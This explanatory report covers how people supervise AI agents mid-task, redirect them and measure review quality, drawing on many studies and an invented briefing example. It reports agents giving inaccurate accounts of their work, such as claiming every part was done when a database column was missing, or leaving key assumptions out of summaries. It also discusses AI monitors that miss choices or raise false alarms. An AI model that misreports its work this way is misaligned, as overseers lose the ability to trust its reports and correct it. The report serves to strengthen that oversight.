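| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

#### What the effect sizes mean

Hedges' g gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

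g = (average with the new display − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation × a correction for small samples

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

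The 95% interval shows roughly which true effects are compatible with the data, and with 12 people it is wide. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, so the display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but can't rule one out. The rise in misplaced confidence is the only one of the four effects whose interval excludes zero, but it barely does, and the researchers made several such comparisons. For the last two rows, they treated each judgement as independent even though the same people made several of them, so those two intervals are probably too narrow.

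Based on the published averages, participants got 35 of 48 judgements right with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The improvement came from accepting two correct answers that people had rejected when they saw only the ordinary trace.

The display's design probably contributed to this. The researchers based it on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The display made the agent's claims easier to find but did not check them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised confidence. They also note that many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

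### Why a summary needs checking

An agent's summary comes from the same model as the work, and usually from the same context, so it will probably repeat any misreading. The agent also can't list an assumption it made without noticing.

Asking the agent whether it has finished may only produce a more detailed claim that it has. In a session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but when the developer tried to add an entry, they got an error because the database was missing a column. In 28% of the episodes in which an agent misreported, it had also broken a stated constraint, often while claiming to have met it.

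The same thing happened with a pizza order in the first Microsoft study. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

A supervisor should therefore check an important claim against something other than the agent's description, such as the source document, the finished file or the output of a tool. Tool output can mislead too. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which checks of a connection to an online service passed only because they reused stored responses and never contacted the live service. For a writing agent, a log showing that it opened all the documents is better evidence than the sentence "I read all the documents", but it doesn't show that the agent took in the important paragraph.

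### Choices that nobody mentions

Some of an agent's most important choices may never appear in its summary. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether AI models can find them. In one of its three parts, the test with deleted conditions, models had trouble finding what a specification had left open.

Another part, SilentSwap, changes five behaviours in each of 100 software projects without making any existing test fail. For example, a program that should count only exact answers as correct might now accept answers with a similar meaning, so it still produces a score but measures something different. Eight models compared the code with its documentation and scored between 0.13 and 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1, for explaining what had changed.

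The remaining part, FeedbackTrace, is closer to a mid-task review. It uses 100 real sessions and cuts each one off just before the developer objects to something the agent decided. The model has to name that decision and point to the evidence. Models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for naming the decision. Three of them pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% in the longest third, though the long sessions may have been harder in other ways. All eight models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

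An AI monitor can also raise too many alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 100 sessions, half of which contained a choice worth raising. The models read either the raw session or a version in which a tool had grouped the evidence by activity.

| Model and input | Flagged when there was something to raise | Flagged when there wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw session | 90% | 88% |
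| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped evidence | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw session | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, grouped evidence | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw session | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3, grouped evidence | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly every session, so its alarms are almost useless for deciding where to look. GLM-5.3 with grouped evidence raised far fewer false alarms but still missed almost half of the choices. A supervisor can use a monitor like this for suggestions, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

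The researchers also added three reviews to Codex, and a person can ask the same questions:

- Does the plan leave open a choice that could change the result?
- Has the agent departed from the plan in a way that needs approval or another check?
- Does the evidence support the conclusion the agent wants to report?

On five research tasks based on known failures, Codex disclosed the main problem every time with the reviews and never without them. In one task, the agent had given a new method a larger search budget than the method it was meant to beat, so the new method's higher score didn't prove it was better. Codex ran each task only once with the reviews and once without, so the results show that such questions can expose a hidden choice, but not how often they would.

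#### Finding missing work

Automated review may be more dependable when the problem is missing work. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that splits a task into criteria, checks for evidence that the agent has met each one, and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't. Its developers tested this separately from the user study, with four small models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each model made 50 attempts to produce 15 outputs from 98 files of invented patient data. The figures show how many runs were complete before and after one audit.

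| Model size | Before the audit | After the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, 34 percentage points. It had often tried to save files where it wasn't allowed to write, and the audit flagged the missing files. The scoring program checked only that the outputs existed, so these figures don't measure whether their contents were right. The test also had no comparison group in which the agent got a second attempt without an audit. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it involved no human reviewers.

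#### Noticing choices during a run

Pu and colleagues' October 2026 study is the closest test of whether people notice such choices mid-run. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched an agent to catch mistakes, but they felt this wasted their time and mostly found the traces impossible to follow. In the test of the researchers' side panel, people built small web tools or made videos, and the typical wait was a little over a minute.

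With the panel, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Six people caught an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one pointed out that this could save money by ending a bad run early. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Suggestions about work too far ahead were tiring, as were suggestions in quick succession. The panel showed one designer programming choices that she had deliberately left to the agent, when she wanted to know about fonts and spacing.

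The study didn't score the finished tools and videos, so we don't know whether the panel improved them. Several participants also said the panel's novelty had made them more engaged. Few supervisors would watch such a panel for three hours, but the agent can save the same kind of list for a planned stop. The supervisor can ask the agent to list a choice only if it would change the conclusions and hasn't already been left to the agent in the brief.

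### What to read first

None of these studies tested a complete reading procedure, but together they support this order:

1. Open the current result. Read the table, draft or file itself before the agent's description of it, and compare it with the limits in the brief.
2. List the choices made since the last check. Start with the agent's list, then work backwards from the result. Every ranking, total and comparison depends on decisions about what to include and how to measure it.
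3. Look at the evidence for each choice that could change the conclusion. Use the source or the tool's output, and check that it supports the choice as well as the individual fact.
4. Ask what the agent didn't find or try. This covers failed searches, documents it never opened, missing figures that it replaced with estimates, and alternatives it dropped.
5. Read the detailed steps only where something doesn't fit. By then the supervisor has a specific question, which makes a long trace much easier to search.

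The supervisor should read the agent's steps last because they take the longest to read and because a sensible process can make a wrong result look right. A supervisor who has already examined the result is probably harder to mislead. Actions that affect the outside world are an exception. If the agent can send messages or delete files, the supervisor should look first at what it sent or deleted, because that is part of the current result.

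### The one-hour check

In the invented example, the agent stops after an hour and sends the table of 120 claims, its two questions and this summary:

> The table is complete. I read all 24 documents, and every claim has a supporting sentence. Every country has an observed permit time. Country C is the fastest at 50 days, followed by Country B at 60. I converted all amounts to euros at the average rate for the year they refer to. I made no other assumptions.

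The analyst opens the table before reading the summary. The work looks sound so far, because the table covers all four of the board's questions for each country and the planned checks of the cited passages turn up no errors.

The analyst next examines the agent's choices. The summary lists only one assumption, about currency, but ranking Country C ahead of Country B requires another, which the analyst writes down: "Both surveys start counting on the same day." The approval request already contains a reminder to check this, but nothing in the summary would have prompted the check.

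Both supporting sentences match their documents exactly, but they don't settle the question. The analyst therefore turns to the surveys' methods pages and finds that Country C's count starts three weeks after the application. Counted the same way as Country B's, Country C's wait is 71 days, so the summary puts the two countries in the wrong order.

The analyst then looks at what the agent couldn't find. The table has no figure for border delays in one country and lists the three documents the agent checked. The analyst searches those documents for "clearance time" and "waiting time" as well as "delay" and also finds no figure, so the gap seems to be real.

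The only remaining question is whether the agent missed the page on Country C's method or read it and lost the information. The trace shows that the agent opened the page. But it read each country's documents in a fresh run and carried forward only the table, which has no column for the day on which a count starts. The information was therefore no longer in its context when it compared the countries. Rereading the documents would not be enough, because the table would still leave out the start day.

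The check has taken 20 minutes. The analyst doesn't approve the request to start writing, so the draft folder stays locked.

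## Redirecting the agent when it errs or the work changes

A redirection either corrects the agent or changes its goal. The hypothetical analyst needs to correct the agent after an hour because the table leaves out the day each survey starts counting. The brief is still right, but the work doesn't meet it. Forty-eight minutes later, the client replaces a country, which changes the goal even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Its work on the old country may be accurate, but nobody needs it any more.

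The supervisor should say whether a redirection corrects an error or changes the goal, since an instruction such as "leave out Country D" could mean either. After an error, everything built on it is suspect until someone has checked it. If the goal has changed, the facts are as reliable as before, but the agent has to work out which of them still matter. A correction may also be worth saving as a lasting rule, whereas a client's change of mind usually isn't.

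### How often developers step in

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the September 2026 version, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back once it had finished, in one of three ways:

- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or a new direction. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field it could have used.
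- In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work. One reverted what the agent had done and asked for a completely different approach.
- In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. One sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported it fixed.

The corrections behind the 45.7% include changes of goal, so the figure isn't an error rate. The labelling instructions group "you changed the wrong file" with "actually, let's do X instead".

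A separate label for whole sessions better shows how often goals change. Users were mainly "mind changers" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. One of them first wanted to hide a command, then decided to remove it. The label describes the dominant pattern, so it may miss a single change in an otherwise steady session. Still, Anthropic found that only 5% of interruptions were meant to change the requirements, which also suggests that corrections are much more common than changes of goal.

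A small AI model classified messages as pushback or not. On 100 messages that people had labelled, it matched their labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on the kind of pushback, so the true rate could be well above or below 45.7%.

The sample is also unusual, consisting of 589 open-source developers who installed a logging tool and published their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code. The collection excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. The figures on interruptions and pushback cover only Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds.

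In the logs, people also interrupted disproportionately often at the end of planning. The tool call that ends planning was the agent's last in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of these users may simply have been rejecting a plan, but they still redirected the agent before it had changed any code, when redirecting it was easiest.

### How well agents take in a new message

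Corrections don't always work. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user corrected it several times. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests what happens after a correction. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map.

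For each task, a model rewrote the request to omit a detail, include a wrong one or add an extra one. A later message added, revised or retracted that detail, so that the rewritten request and the message together meant the same as the original task. The researchers ran each agent on the faulty request to count its actions, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through.

The table shows how many tasks the agents completed correctly without the message and with it, calculated from the published counts.

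| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The agents clearly used the messages, but even the best one failed almost half the tasks. We can't tell how many of those failures the interruption caused, because no agent received the complete request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption.

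Most successful recoveries were quick. With additions, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within 30. If it hadn't succeeded after ten actions, it had only about a one in ten chance of doing so in the next 20. Opus averaged about ten actions on these tasks, so these numbers won't transfer to a three-hour run. It still makes sense to check the first few things an agent does after a redirection.

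The timing of the message made little difference to the two strongest models. When it came 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through a task, Opus completed 47%, 56%, 55% and 57% of the tasks respectively, and Sonnet completed 47%, 44%, 41% and 42%. The paper reports that weaker models did worse with late messages, but its table repeats several rows for different models, so that result needs checking.

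Zou and colleagues also sent up to three messages per task. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, so these gains don't show that interruptions themselves help. Opus succeeded less often after three messages (42%) than when it needed only one (52% to 55%), even though it ended up with the same information in both cases. This is some reason to collect several changes and send them together, although the requests with three faults started out further from the goal, which may explain part of the gap.

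Failed recoveries took a lot of extra work. In tasks that an agent failed both with and without a message adding a requirement, the message made Opus write 351 more tokens on average, Sonnet 1,128 and Haiku 2,624. Sonnet also failed four tasks that it had completed without the message, and took about 22 more actions on each. Agents that succeeded either way needed little extra effort.

In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent had already entered another starting point on the map website. It acknowledged the message but never properly replaced the old starting point, so it reported the times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering.

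### Newer agents and harder changes

The models in InterruptBench date from 2025, and its messages never invalidated work the agent had already done. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 newer coding agents on harder changes. They let an agent start a task, saved its state and resumed it from there twice, once with no change and once with a change that affected the task, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks.

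| Agent | Success without a change | Success after a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |

All 17 agents did worse after a change, although the scoring was also stricter. Besides completing the task, an agent had to recover properly and recheck the current state where applicable. One run counted as a failure because the agent removed a feature that a collaborator had added during the run, even though all 39 of the project's original tests passed.

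Only three of the 12 kinds of change concerned requirements, feedback or goals. The others included edits by other people and changes in how tools worked. One of the three was a requirement that the agent learned about only during the run. For that kind, 13 of the 17 agents never succeeded both with and without the change. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of success in both conditions, at 16%. So the problem remains with newer models, at least in software.

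Late changes hurt the strongest agents more than early ones did. For the four in the table, the share of tasks completed both with and without the change was 12 to 20 percentage points lower when the change came late in the schedule than when it came early. This differs from the result for Opus 4.5 in InterruptBench, possibly because a late change in SWE-Shift can make more finished work obsolete, whereas the messages in InterruptBench only supplied information.

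### When requirements arrive in pieces

A supervisor may also reveal the goal gradually without changing it. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and gave models at most one piece per message. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers, and they didn't recover once they had made a mistake.

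*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports a performance loss of about 30%. *SeDT* (2026) attributes most of this loss to inconsistency. The models' ability fell by 16%, while their unreliability, or how much results vary between attempts at the same task, rose by 112%. A supervisor who sees one good result from a long exchange therefore shouldn't count on the next being as good.

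Later work has reduced the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in several models and trained them to recover 75% to 100% of it. *Intent Mismatch* used another model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which recovered much of the loss without retraining the model that did the work. A supervisor can do the same by writing "Replace Country D with Country E in every section" instead of "E now, not D".

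Current coding agents can do better when requirements arrive in stages. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 software tasks. The models completed 40.3% when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when they received them in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures along the way.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding. The agent got another turn to work on the code at each stage, and the extra effort alone may have helped. It could also build and test what was requested at each stage, while one piece of a split instruction may mean little without the others. It seems reasonable to hand over a large job one usable part at a time, but to give all the conditions for each part together.

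The same study found that reporting a failure rarely fixes everything. Of the stages that still failed after the agent's first attempt, only 15.4% were fully correct after up to two reports. When agents repaired an individual requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Later work also broke 11.4% of the requirements that had been working. New requests in this test never withdrew an old one, so replacing a country could well be harder.

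### Five ways to redirect

The supervisor can send a message while the agent keeps running. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code reads it after the current tool calls finish. That is soon enough for a preference about headings, but too late if the running command is the problem. Other products may behave differently, so it is worth testing this on a harmless task first.

Stopping the agent before correcting it is safer when its next steps would add to the damage or when the correction needs a careful answer. The agent still has the old instructions and its own mistaken conclusions in its context, so the supervisor has to specify which of them no longer apply.

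Returning to a saved state works well when the agent started well and then made an isolated mistake. It can't fix a faulty plan or recall a sent email, and it discards any good work done since that state was saved.

For a small fix, editing the work directly may be quickest for the supervisor. Agents in SWE-Shift handled a user's edits much better than new requirements. In 64% of cases, Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without such edits, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 61%. But an agent may later remove the edit while working on something else, as happened to the collaborator's feature, so the supervisor should tell the agent what has changed and that the change must stay.

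The last option is to restart with a new brief, as one developer in the Microsoft interviews did when corrections failed. *MAIGO* (2026) identifies a likely cause, at least in split conversations, where the main failure is that a model's earlier replies contaminate its later ones. A new conversation removes those replies, but it also discards everything useful in the history, as *SeDT* points out.

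A supervisor can avoid much of that loss by starting a new conversation with the same files. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this on five of their agents. They first announced the change, then also let the agent look up the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. The last step brought the largest gain for four of the five. Together, the three steps raised success rates by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only to between 11% and 18%. Letting the agents use far more text after the change had little effect beyond a certain point.

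When restarting an agent, the supervisor should rewrite the brief instead of resending the old messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains why recorded messages don't transfer to a new run. A user may have criticized the first agent for saving a change too early, but the next agent may never do that. The new brief should include the lasting requirement behind the complaint, such as "show me the change before you save it".

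### What to put in the message

A redirection should cover five things:

1. **What has changed.** Give the new fact or instruction explicitly, and say whether it corrects an error or changes the goal.
2. **What still holds.** Name the limits and finished parts that the agent must keep, since fixing one thing often breaks another.
3. **What to undo.** The agent may have to remove text, reset a search or replace a value it entered earlier, like the starting point on the map.
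4. **What to recheck.** List the totals, rankings and conclusions that used the old information. The agent should go back to the current files or sources instead of relying on what it read before the change.
5. **A restatement.** Have the agent say what it will change and what it will leave alone, then wait for a reply.

None of these studies tested the whole list. The first four parts respond to failures that the studies observed, while the restatement is a precaution. Restating takes the agent a few seconds and can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it says.

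In the invented example, the analyst answers the agent's two questions after the one-hour check and adds this correction:

> Country C's survey starts counting three weeks after the application, so its wait is 71 days by Country B's count, not 50. The brief hasn't changed. Add a column to the table for the day each survey starts counting, taken from the surveys' methods pages. Keep the other columns as they are. Discard the ranking in your summary and redo it, counting every wait from the day of application. Before you start, tell me what you will change and what you will leave alone, and wait for my reply.

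The agent fills in the column, and Country B moves ahead of Country C. The analyst checks the start days against the surveys and unlocks the draft folder. The first country section also passes its check.

### Continue or restart

After 1.8 hours, the client replaces Country D with Country E. The analyst stops the agent, which is in the middle of Country D's section, and compares the time each option would take. The method is original arithmetic, and all the inputs are invented:

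continuing = remaining work + rework + chance of a repair × length of the repair

The original task has 1.2 hours left. Reading Country E's documents and replacing the work on Country D should take half an hour. The analyst also estimates a 30% chance that something about Country D will remain in the draft and take an hour to find and repair. Continuing would therefore take 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.0 hours on average, while a complete restart would take 3.

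Now suppose the agent had used Country D as the standard of comparison throughout the draft. Rework might take an hour, with a 60% chance of a further two-hour repair. Continuing would take an expected 1.2 + 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4 hours, so restarting would be better.

When a restart takes as long as the original run, continuing is worthwhile if the rework and expected repair together take less time than the agent has already worked. Here that limit is 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 hours in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

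The chance of a repair is the hardest input to estimate, but it doesn't affect the choice in the first case, because continuing would take only 2.7 hours even if the repair were certain. In the second case, restarting is better only if the chance is above 40%. The low repair rates that Feng, Wu and colleagues found are a reason not to guess too low.

A fresh run can go wrong too. If it had a 20% chance of needing a two-hour repair, a restart would take 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 hours on average, the same as continuing in the second case. The calculation also leaves out the supervisor's time, which a restart may increase because someone has to review the early work again.

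The analyst can restart faster by opening a new conversation and keeping the corrected table. Reading Country E's documents would take about 0.2 hours and writing the whole briefing two hours, for a total of 2.2 hours. That is much less time than either option in the second case, and only slightly more than continuing in the first.

| Option | Country D in its own section | Country D used throughout |
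| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 2.0 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Restart with the corrected table | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Restart from nothing | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |

A difference of 12 minutes is too small to settle the choice, given how rough the estimates are. The analyst continues because one section has already passed review. The documents on Country D come out of the agent's folder, since their permit times could distract it, and five documents on Country E go in. The analyst then writes:

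> The client has replaced Country D with Country E. This is a new request, not a correction. The purpose, the 12-page limit, the four questions, the rules on sources and the table rows on the other countries still hold. Move Country D's rows and its unfinished section to the folder "Removed". Read documents 41 to 45, which cover Country E, and add their facts to the table, including the day on which any survey starts counting. Then recheck every ranking, total and comparison that could have included Country D or should now include Country E. Before you change anything, list the changes you will make and the files they affect, and wait for my reply.

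The agent's list includes the table, the order of the countries and the final comparison, but omits the finished section on Country B. That section opens by saying Country B has the shortest permit wait, which may no longer be true once Country E is in the table. The analyst adds the section to the list and tells the agent to continue.

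## Checking whether the supervision works

A high approval rate is as ambiguous for an agent's finished work as it is for permission prompts, because it depends on both the work and the reviewer. If the reviewer never rejects good work, then

share rejected = share of work with a serious error × share of those errors the reviewer catches

To find out how many errors a reviewer misses, a supervisor has to measure something besides the reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer rejects 3% of an agent's work, the agent could be making serious errors in 3% of its work, with the reviewer catching them all. The agent could also be making them in 30%, with the reviewer catching one in ten, in which case 27 of every 97 approved pieces contain serious errors.

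### Four further measures

The most direct method is for someone other than the reviewer to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic's experiment did this with one dangerous command per tester. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the method for agents' work and cites research on airport baggage screening, where the X-ray software inserts images of threats. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same test for the people who review agents' work at AI companies, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test.

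A test with planted errors also needs some work without them, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes automated checks that stopped 64 of 65 planted defects in scientific code. But one of those checks, an AI reviewer, rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Most of its objections identified real weaknesses, so work without planted errors may still have flaws.

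A second option is to have another person review a sample without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. If both read the same uncorrected work, you can roughly estimate how many errors they both missed from how many they both found. Suppose the first reviewer finds six errors and the second finds five, including three of the first reviewer's six. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so their five are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about ten. Together they found eight, so they both missed about two.

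That estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, so extra reviewers helped a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Missing information is hard for people to notice too, though they may otherwise miss different errors than AI systems do.

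Faults found after approval show what the review missed in real work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording how serious each fault was and whether someone found it during review, after review or once the work was in use. A low count may only mean that nobody looked, and some faults take a long time to appear. If a briefing is wrong about how long a permit takes, the error might surface a year later, when the client's warehouse opens late.

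The share of reviews that changed the outcome is the weakest of the four measures on its own, because a low share is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. It can still help identify stops that only cause delay, which the opinion piece in The Business Times recommends that banks look for. The supervisor should also record whether each change was an improvement, because reviewers whose employer rewards changes will make unnecessary ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such record can turn into workplace surveillance.

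### Code review over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* examines whether people review agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. The study covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes that agents proposed to public software projects in 2025, and 11,429 reviews in all.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
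| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from proposal to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The first three rows compare the first tenth of reviews with the last tenth. Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. The last row compares the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and the wait became 3.5 times as long. Approvals rose less when compared by halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more likely to approve and 28% became less likely. Even at the end, more than half of the reviews didn't approve the change, so the reviewers were not approving everything by reflex.

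For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of changes that people had written in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below approval of the agents' changes. The gap widened in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human code.

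#### Did the agents simply get better?

The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but improved agents or well-placed trust would explain their evidence nearly as well. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more while inspecting the code as closely as before, so they take the fall in comments as a sign of less inspection. But an equally careful reviewer would also write fewer comments if the code had fewer faults. People also tend to have less to add when they approve, so comments would fall as approvals rose anyway.

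The comparison with human code makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the agents had improved, which would produce the same pattern.

Two other checks address that possibility more directly. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas it should have risen with the date if the agents were getting better. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9 to 10 points), so one agent's improvement can't explain the whole rise. Neither check is conclusive. Reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate when the median reviewer did only 17 reviews. All the main agents also received updates during the year, which could have improved them all.

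The agents' changes didn't get smaller, so reviewers' work didn't get easier in that respect. The longer wait could reflect a growing queue or a change in when agents submitted their work. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. Habituation is a plausible explanation for these results, but planting errors for reviewers to find would have been a far better test of it.

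#### When there is too much to review

Reviewers may also do less because they run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical head wanted AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

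| Share of changes with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more work. If so, the remedy is to give each reviewer less to check. *Habituation at the Gate* instead recommends rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals, which makes sense if the cause is repetition but wouldn't reduce the amount of work to review.

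The quality figures stayed steady. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The reviews that disappeared may have been finding few problems. But as the volume of changes grows, the number of reversals can rise even if their share falls, and neither figure shows whether code has security holes or is hard to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

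AI-written code doesn't always get less scrutiny, either. At the same company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

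### Can supervising an agent weaken the supervisor?

A reviewer with plenty of time still has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make mistakes harder to recognise in two ways. The agents' design gives people long, fast-moving records and frequent approval requests, which encourage quick judgements. Over months of use, people also do less of the task themselves and lose the skill they need to judge it. The second point extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does alone, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

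They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next agent may then produce more of both, making careful review even harder.

The paper's evidence for lost skill is uneven. The most relevant source is probably an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised concerns about their skills after they had worked with AI. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone reviews an agent's work. The paper also draws on personal accounts and on the Microsoft interviews, in which developers said they felt distant from code they had to review. None of these sources tested whether the same people became worse at finding an agent's errors after months of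 supervising it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.
- Better explanations and records may solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The Microsoft display that raised confidence without improving accuracy supports them here.
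- Better-aligned agents may need no oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on approvals can't replace oversight if the approvals themselves are careless.

The paper makes a good case for measuring skill but doesn't establish how fast people lose it. Its suggestion to do the underlying task without AI from time to time is still worth following. An analyst who builds one country's table by hand every few months gets practice and can compare the result with the agent's table to see what the usual review misses.

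### When a person makes the result worse

An AI system with a human reviewer may not do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone in the same experiment. On average, the combination did worse (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

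This doesn't mean that AI made people worse. Compared with people working alone, the combination did considerably better (g = 0.64). It fell short of the better of the two mainly when the AI was the stronger one:

| Task in one of the experiments | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

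Across all the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

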